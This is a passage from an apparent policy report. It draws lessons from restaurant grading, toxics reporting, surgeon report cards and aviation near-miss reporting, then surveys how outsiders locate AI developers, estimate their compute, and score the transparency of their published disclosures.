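The cities where posting grades was voluntary offer a rough test of the theory that buyers assume the worst of a seller who discloses nothing. Restaurants with lower grades in those cities did not earn significantly less than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suspect that customers who saw no card assumed the inspector hadn't come yet. Inspection scores rose anyway, but restaurants may have been preparing for display to become compulsory.

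Once the cards came in, an implausible number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were overlooking a violation to spare them a B. Because higher scores didn't prove that kitchens were cleaner, the two economists looked at illness. In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related digestive disorders fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive disorders rose slightly in Los Angeles, so the fall was not part of a general decline. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards had cut food-related admissions by 20%.

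Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study came out, and people often cited the 20% figure in the debates. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined that figure with hospital data going back to 1983. It found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grade cards arrived. The main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling by 1996, and in 1998 they fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 40% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

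Ho and colleagues then ran the original model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998, and estimated almost the same benefit there. They also found a flaw in the model, which assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when food-related admissions fell and the others rose. The table gives their estimates for compulsory display in 1995–1999, converted from logarithms to percentages.

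| Model | Area treated as having new cards | Compared with | Change in food-related admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Los Angeles | Rest of California | −27% |
| Original | Rest of Southern California | Rest of the state, including Los Angeles | −24% |
| Corrected | Los Angeles | Rest of California | −18% |
| Corrected, counting campylobacter, another common food-borne infection | Los Angeles | Rest of California | −10% (not significant) |
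| Corrected | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | 0% |

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, accepted that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California but maintained that it was pronounced compared with central and northern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grade cards had also made food safer in nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Any benefit should also have appeared first in Los Angeles, where inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, but the fall came everywhere at once.

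The outbreak is the better explanation. But the cards may still have prevented some illness, because Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 of these admissions a year, few enough for a single outbreak to hide an effect. In the working-paper version of their study, Ho and colleagues warned that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. They did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners responded to the cards still stands.

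New York City began posting restaurant letter grades in 2010, and its results raise a similar problem. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that salmonella infections then fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But with the counties around the city separated out, infections had fallen by 7.5% a year there and 8.8% in the city. Commuters who eat in Manhattan could explain some of the decline in those counties, more plausibly than diners could in Southern California. The city had also changed how often it inspected, raised the risk of fines and offered more training, so Firestone and Hedberg claim only an association.

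### The Toxics Release Inventory

The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial plants above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but the law doesn't require them to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures.

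Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by more than 40% in the first decade. The law applied in every state at once, so there is no comparison group for measuring how much of the fall it caused. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The evidence that investors paid attention is stronger. The political scientist James Hamilton found in 1995 that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out.

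The larger doubt is whether actual releases fell as much as reported releases. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure even when releases haven't changed. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors and found that the large drops firms reported did not always come with similar drops in the readings.

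They also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many naturally occurring datasets, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. If the monitor readings for a chemical follow this pattern but the companies' figures don't, someone may have guessed or made up numbers. Neither test is conclusive, because monitors also pick up pollution from sources that don't report, and honest rounding can change the digits.

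Some plants failed to report at all. An enforcement programme in Minnesota found many of them, but they tended to be small polluters and barely affected the totals. Errors can also make a place look worse than it is. The EPA's public data showed a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, but when ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate, the hot spot turned out not to exist.

EPA staff check the figures by calling plants, including those that report the largest changes from the previous year, according to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*. Some mistakes still get through. More than thirty years after the programme began, the agency's inspector general warned that the public figures for sewage treatment works were inaccurate, according to infoDOCKET's *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019).

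### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The results looked excellent at first, with New York's adjusted death rate falling by 41% between 1989 and 1992.

That rate counts only people who had the operation. Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of dying and 10 very ill ones with a 20% risk. If she operates on all of them, she can expect 3.8 deaths per hundred operations. If she turns away the very ill patients, she can expect two per hundred without being any better at surgery. The adjustment is supposed to remove this advantage, but a surgeon can see signs of frailty that the state's forms don't record.

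David Dranove and three other economists got around the problem in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used national records of elderly patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme, and followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals can't choose who has a heart attack. They then compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states that had no report cards.

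After the two states introduced report cards, their bypass patients were healthier than before, relative to bypass patients elsewhere. Very ill patients also became more likely to go to hospitals suited to treating them. But overall, spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and his colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Ho and colleagues attribute that result to hospitals' selection of patients.

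Doctors' own accounts fit this. In a survey of Pennsylvania heart specialists published in 1996, 63% of surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Most cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said the report had little or no influence on their referrals.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

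The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about such near misses, but pilots had little reason to report them to an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports instead. A pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes identifying details, warns the FAA and airlines about hazards, and puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database.

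The promise of confidentiality has clearly encouraged people to be candid. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in well over a million reports, many about their own mistakes. It is much harder to show that the reports prevented crashes, because the scheme covered the whole country, which left no comparison group, and flying became safer for many other reasons. After the 1974 crash, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. NASA cautions that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

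Kolt and colleagues' proposal that AI developers share near misses resembles the aviation system. But an AI company would be much easier to identify from an anonymized report than a pilot is, because there are only a few AI companies and many thousands of pilots. Pilots also risk their own lives when a hazard goes unreported. The aviation model therefore seems to fit AI companies' employees better than the companies themselves, which bear most of the legal duties to report incidents.

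### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

These cases suggest that disclosure works when the published measure tracks the harm, readers can act on it, and someone checks its accuracy. AI developers' disclosures only partly meet each condition.

A measure can be closely related to the harm and still mislead. Surgeons could improve their death rates by choosing healthier patients. The TRI's headline totals measure chemicals by weight, so a factory can improve its total by switching to a smaller amount of a more poisonous one. Leslie himself told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that the restaurant results don't apply everywhere. He expected health insurers to change their behaviour to earn a better grade even if the criteria were poor.

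AI has no measure of safety as widely accepted as a death rate, and Bommasani and colleagues say the field still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Brackwater could leave out the kinds of request its model handles badly, then report that the model refused 99% of dangerous requests. A rule requiring it to publish this percentage would encourage it to avoid the hard cases, as the surgeons did. Publishing the full method, or letting an outsider choose the requests, would make that harder.

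Restaurant customers are an unusually good audience for disclosure because they would be the ones to fall ill, there is usually another restaurant nearby, and they see the hygiene card just before they decide where to eat. That timing matters a lot. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of hygiene scores in San Francisco, found that posting the scores on Yelp, a review website, cut intended purchases from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. An explicit warning about poor hygiene cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second one.

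The TRI is a closer comparison because the people an AI company's models could harm may not be its customers. People who breathe a factory's fumes often aren't its customers either, and have to act through investors, newspapers, courts or politicians. Investors did respond to the first TRI figures, but they respond to expected costs, so they have no reason to sell over a danger that would never cost Brackwater anything. For AI, disclosure probably needs a regulator, insurer or large customer willing to demand changes.

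Checks on accuracy cost money and don't always work. Los Angeles carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, and the share of restaurants with an A had risen from 58% to 83%. Some of that rise may reflect lenient grading, given the spike in scores at 90. AI assessors could face similar pressure to be lenient if they depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account of an unreleased model unless it gives them access, much as readers of the TRI have to rely on factories' own reports where there is no monitor nearby.

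The effect of disclosure is also much harder to measure in AI. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, hundreds of relevant hospital admissions a year and neighbouring counties for comparison, and economists still disagreed about whether its restaurant grade cards had prevented any illness. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and the catastrophes that worry people most have not happened. Comparing companies' transparency scores before and after a rule can show whether they publish more, but not whether a catastrophe has become less likely.

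## Locating developers and measuring their resources from outside

The first attempts to list the organisations trying to build very advanced AI relied on what those organisations published about themselves. Researchers now learn more by looking for chips, buildings and electricity use, because a developer that keeps quiet about its plans still can't easily hide a building that uses as much power as a city.

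### Two surveys of AGI projects

Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to identify every active project to develop AGI. He runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. He searched 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings, two online lists of projects, and Google's web and academic search engines, then added projects he already knew about. For each project he recorded seven attributes:

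- the type of institution
- the country or countries
- whether it published its code
- whether it had military connections
- its stated goals
- how much it engaged with AGI safety
- its size

Seth Baum's 2017 survey of artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects found 45 in 30 countries. Most belonged to companies or universities, and most were in the United States. The only ones entirely outside the US and its allies were in China or Russia, and all six Chinese projects were small. Most of the 45 did no visible work on AGI safety, and universities gave it even less attention than companies. The three largest were DeepMind, the Human Brain Project in Lausanne, and OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit.

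GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers. It counted 72 projects in 37 countries, and companies ran a larger share of them than in the first survey. The big corporate projects tended to work on safety and say they wanted to benefit humanity, while academic projects and small private companies mostly did no safety work.

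The second survey counted 70 projects that had existed in 2017, so Baum's first survey had found at most 64% of them. Even the later count is a lower bound, because both surveys used only public information. A secret project would not appear in either one, and a keyword search could easily miss a team that never described its work as AGI.

Public statements are also a weak guide to what a project is like. GCRI points out that few companies listed profit as a goal, though many presumably had it. A company that wrote nothing about safety may have worked on it privately. The 2020 survey found no large government or military project, but a military project would have had the strongest reason to stay secret.

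Changes in the field have since made a count of projects less useful. GCRI measured size by staff numbers, and in 2020 the largest project had over 100 times as many people as the smallest. The most important gap is now in computing power. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, and most of the 72 projects could never have competed at that scale. China, which had six small projects in the first survey, now has several developers at or near the frontier.

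### Finding the buildings

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists machines instead of projects. Its dataset, compiled from company announcements, existing rankings and web searches, covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips. Its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts (MW) of power.

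The researchers estimated that their dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It included 43% of Meta's chips, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of those in Amazon's cloud division and none of Apple's. They could identify a likely machine for half of the 25 largest known training runs, but had official confirmation for only a third. They expected their hardware cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true figure 90% of the time.

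Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains that dataset, has since improved on this coverage by studying individual sites. According to the *Methodology* for its list of data centres, a search usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. If the source gives only a rough location, the researchers look through satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land there and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

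From above, an AI data centre looks a lot like a warehouse or a factory. Three features together usually distinguish it: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units also give an estimate of the site's power, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat:

IT power = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead.

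IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can use. The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, implied almost exactly the same capacity.

Data centers' backup generators burn diesel, so a company in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit to install them. The application may list every generator, and sometimes the owner, the address and the number of buildings planned. But companies change their plans, and many local governments don't put permits online. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images as an independent check on permits and company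 publications.

Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building at the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas. The sources' figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. They estimate that 80% of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but their worst mistakes can be larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, for example, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which they realised was impossible for a building of that size.

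The list now has 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. Epoch AI gives these as the five largest:

| Data centre | Owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

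An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI, which SpaceX bought.

The ranking of the largest AI data centers is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. Colossus 2 now leads by 20%, which is less than the usual error in the estimates. Any such ranking also goes out of date quickly, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

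As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is several times the coverage of the 2025 dataset. Some of the missing capacity is probably in sites below 100 MW, which attract less attention, or in countries where permits are hard to get.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Researchers can use chip sales to estimate total computing resources without finding every data centre. Epoch AI's researchers estimate how many AI chips Nvidia and other suppliers have sold, mainly from the suppliers' accounts, then divide them among buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for this step starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. The researchers split that half among companies using analysts' estimates, and check the result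 against each company's capital spending.

On these estimates, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* ranks Google first, with around 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. About three-quarters of Google's share is TPUs, chips it designs itself. Pilz and colleagues' dataset covered less than 4% of all TPUs, so it missed most of Google's computing power.

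Owners often rent their chips to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Google divides its chips between Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
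|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its total power over several years: about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how much of Google's computing power it gets. OpenAI probably had more than Anthropic, but these figures don't show whether it had more than Google DeepMind.

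The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million in January 2026, so the five developers were using roughly 40% of it. Much of the rest runs advertising systems, cloud services and smaller companies' models. A country or company can therefore own many AI chips without being close to the frontier.

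Each country's share of AI hardware depends on whether one counts by location or by owner. Pilz and colleagues counted the computing power physically in each country, and in March 2025 found about 75% of it in the United States and 15% in China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to count chips by owner, and attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 6%, to China. China's actual share is probably somewhat higher, because the data leave out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

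China's own chips don't yet close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. Two buildings with the same power supply can therefore differ a lot in computing power.

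### From megawatts to a training run

Companies seldom say how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders try to estimate it from the size of the data centre. Suppose satellite photographs show that Brackwater has opened a second site with 100 MW of IT power. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts each. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, Brackwater's site would hold about 70,000 H100s.

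Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have long used for training. In practice a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips, so suppose it achieves 35% of that speed. This percentage is its utilisation. If Brackwater uses the whole site for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, the training compute is:

70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

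The photographs support only the first number in that calculation, and that number also depends on the type of chip. Brackwater may achieve more or less than 35% utilisation, and it may use most of the site to serve customers or run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power to serve customers and half for research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went on experiments instead of final training runs. The table gives the result for different assumptions, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

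| Utilisation | Whole site used for the run | Half | One-tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 35% | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.27 |

The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, and the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's law falls between them. Other assumptions widen the range. If Brackwater trains in 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI believes most frontier developers do, each chip can work about twice as fast. If the site is as efficient as Abilene, it has about 124,000 H100-equivalents instead of 70,000, and if it is only as efficient as Horinger, it has about 48,000. Brackwater may also have trained the model across several sites, as Pilz and colleagues report OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done.

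An estimate like this can show that a company is able to train a frontier model, or that it almost certainly isn't, but it can't show that the company has trained one. A tip about how Brackwater uses the building would narrow the range more than a sharper photograph would.

### How capable the models are

A developer with better methods can train a stronger model on fewer chips, so outsiders have to test what its models can do to learn how far along it is.

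METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take to do them. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR found in its first study of this kind, published in March 2025, that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, its horizon could be much longer than the tasks can measure.

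Capability indices combine many tests into one number. Epoch AI's index assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

The number a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points better scores 73% and one 20 points better scores 88%. Fitting the formula to all the results at once places every model on the same scale, even if some were never given the same test. The scale measures performance on the kinds of test used to build it, so a model that is unusually good at biology, for example, may get an ordinary overall score.

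Researchers have used such tests to measure how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and the first open model matching it. In late 2024, Epoch AI's researchers compared results on individual tests and found lags of 5 to 22 months. A year later, they used the index and found an average lag of about three months. The two figures come from different methods, so the difference between them doesn't prove that open models caught up by that much. Both are also too old to measure the gap in late 2026.

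The lag between releases can understate how far ahead the leading companies are. Suppose Brackwater finishes a model in January and starts selling access in May. In August another company finishes an open model that is just as good and releases it immediately. The public record shows a lag of three months, but Brackwater had that capability seven months earlier and may have built something better since.

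METR's tests and Epoch AI's index can include a model only after someone outside the company has used it or the company has published its scores. Outside rankings therefore show which company has released the strongest model, but a different company could have the strongest unreleased model.

### Could a project stay hidden?

Most research on finding secret AI projects comes from people designing international agreements to limit AI. They need to know whether a country could sign and then cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asked at what size a data centre becomes too small to find. Their estimates for a site that nobody is trying to hide are roughly these:

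| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from above | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

A 10 MW data centre is easier to identify from outside than a much smaller one, mainly because of its cooling equipment. A 10 MW site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so an array of towers beside a small building is unusual. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. There may be only 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world above 10 MW, though this is probably an undercount, while millions of ordinary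 commercial customers use about as much power as a 0.1 MW site.

The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes from one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Amazon's standard data centres may be an exception. According to Epoch AI, they have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips, which would probably draw more than 10 MW. Epoch AI does find these buildings, but with the help of news reports and permits.

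Concealment makes the task harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They also admit that nobody has studied concealment much. At the top of that range, a site running for 90 days at 35% utilisation would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, more than in the Brackwater example, but it would have only about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. A secret project of that size could train a powerful model, but it would struggle to keep up with the leading companies unless it had much better methods or stole their work.

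Chip sales limit how large a hidden site could be. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, apart from the 1.12 million in China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unexplained. This limit is very loose, because a million chips in one place would need around a gigawatt, about as much as New Carlisle, and a site like that would be very hard to overlook.

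Unlike a company, a government can hide a data centre by putting it underground, keeping it out of public records and generating the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough to power about 100,000 H100s. It also warns that outsiders may not be able to tell an underground data centre from other underground construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors would struggle to find an underwater data centre if its owners kept the secret well. But according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody knows whether underwater sites could work at the scale frontier training needs.

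People may be a better source than photographs, because thousands of suppliers, builders and engineers could know about a large project and any of them might talk. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that a group secretly training a model across many small sites would very likely be detected. MIRI campaigns for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development, and the paper's conclusion assumes that such an agreement exists and that governments are working together to enforce it. Without an agreement, a country would have to rely on its own spies, and other governments might never hear what they found.

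A state might also take over data centres that are already publicly known. Epoch AI estimates that a US national AI project could move the growth of training runs forward by about a year merely by bringing existing computing power under one organisation. Satellite images would show the same buildings drawing the same power. The sign of the new project would be a change in who was using the chips, but Epoch AI often can't tell who is using them even at ordinary commercial data centres.

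## Scoring what companies publish and promise

To judge how carefully a developer works, outsiders mostly read the company's own system cards, safety frameworks, usage policies and public pledges, because satellite images and chip sales reveal little about this. Companies word these documents very differently, so several research groups convert them into scores that readers can compare.

### From a document to a score

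Scorers first write a list of indicators, which are questions about what a company discloses or promises, and a rule for when each one earns a point. They then collect evidence, usually from the company's own publications. Two people apply the rules separately and discuss any disagreements. Some scorers also send the company its draft result so it can point out what they missed.

Suppose a developer gets a point on one indicator for naming the outside bodies it hired to assess its model's risks. Brackwater's system card mentions only "independent experts", so it gets no point. During the reply period, Brackwater publishes the name of a consultancy and gets the point. It would get the same point however competent or independent the consultancy was.

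Such scores are easier to check than expert panels' letter grades, because anyone can look up the rule and the evidence behind each point. But the scorers still decide what to ask, how strict to be and how much each answer counts.

### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about the company and its flagship model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third edition and compares them with the first two.

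| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the evidence | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

In 2024 the researchers kept the original questions but asked each company to submit a report, which could include facts it had never published. Companies newly disclosed information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise in the mean score. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer got roughly half of their points from new disclosures. Some disclosures took little effort, such as several companies' reports that they used no human labour to create training data. Even so, the 2024 edition is good evidence that scoring can get companies to disclose information, whether or not it changes their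 behaviour in other ways.

For 2025 the researchers rewrote most of the indicators. They thought the old rules had rewarded useless answers, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". They now ask which capabilities the company specifically trained the model to have. In the new set, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and the effects of that use.

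The researchers contacted 23 companies, but only seven agreed to submit reports, half as many as in 2024. They compiled reports themselves for six more, including Anthropic and xAI, and had an AI agent search for the same evidence in parallel. On average, the agent missed information the humans had found on eight indicators per company and found information they had overlooked on 13.

Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies then had a week to send a first response. Their replies, along with a few corrections for consistency, raised the average score by 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the final average.

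### Why the average fell

The mean score dropped from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a reversal of earlier progress, but the questions, the companies and how evidence was collected all changed between the two editions. They acknowledge these changes but don't estimate how much each one contributed, though their figures for individual companies allow a rough estimate.

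| Companies compared | Mean in 2024 | Mean in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| Eight companies in both editions | 53 | 47 | −6 |
| Six of those eight, which wrote their own reports both times | 53 | 52 | −1 |

A ninth company, AI21 Labs, also appeared in both editions and wrote its own reports. The table leaves it out because Wan and colleagues say only that its score fell slightly. Including it would make the last two falls a little larger.

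About two-thirds of the 17-point fall therefore comes from the change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, while the 2024 companies missing from the second row had averaged about 65.

Most of the remaining fall comes from Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Reports compiled by the researchers scored about half as high as those from companies, partly because an outsider can't supply facts that a company hasn't published. But that difference may not explain all of Mistral's 37-point loss, because its flagship model had also changed from open to closed.

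The average for the last six companies hardly moved because large changes cancelled out. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Amazon 2.

The effect of the new indicators is harder to isolate. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine were unchanged. A stricter indicator can lower a company's score even if the company publishes the same information as before. Wan and colleagues compared answers on the nine unchanged indicators, but they give examples rather than a separate score.

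Some of those examples show companies disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta still gave the type of chip it had used, but not how many. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower the second time. Several large developers seem to have become more secretive, but most of the drop in the average comes from scoring different companies.

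### What companies leave out

Companies disclosed least about their training data. On average they earned 15% of the points for describing its properties, such as its size and languages. They earned 25% for reporting how much people use their models and for what, 26% for compute, and 29% for their models' impact. They did much better on usage policies (69%), which they need anyway to run a product.

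No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model may memorise the answers to test questions in its training data, so without this disclosure readers can't tell how much a high score means. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues point out that publishing good capability results helps a company sell its model, while publishing risk results can expose it to lawsuits.

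Similar incentives may explain the other gaps. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and rivals could learn from compute figures. Google told the researchers that its FLOP counts, combined with other details, might let competitors work out its methods. By Epoch AI's estimates, the models that use the most compute come from the developers that disclose the least about it, so outside estimates of training compute are hardest to check for those models.

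The overall score is a poor guide to how open a company is about safety, because every indicator has equal weight. Disclosing how much water was used in training counts as much as disclosing a risk evaluation. The table shows how some companies scored on particular subjects.

| Company | Overall score | Compute | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
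| Writer | 72 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 41 | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Amazon | 39 | 11% | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Meta | 31 | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

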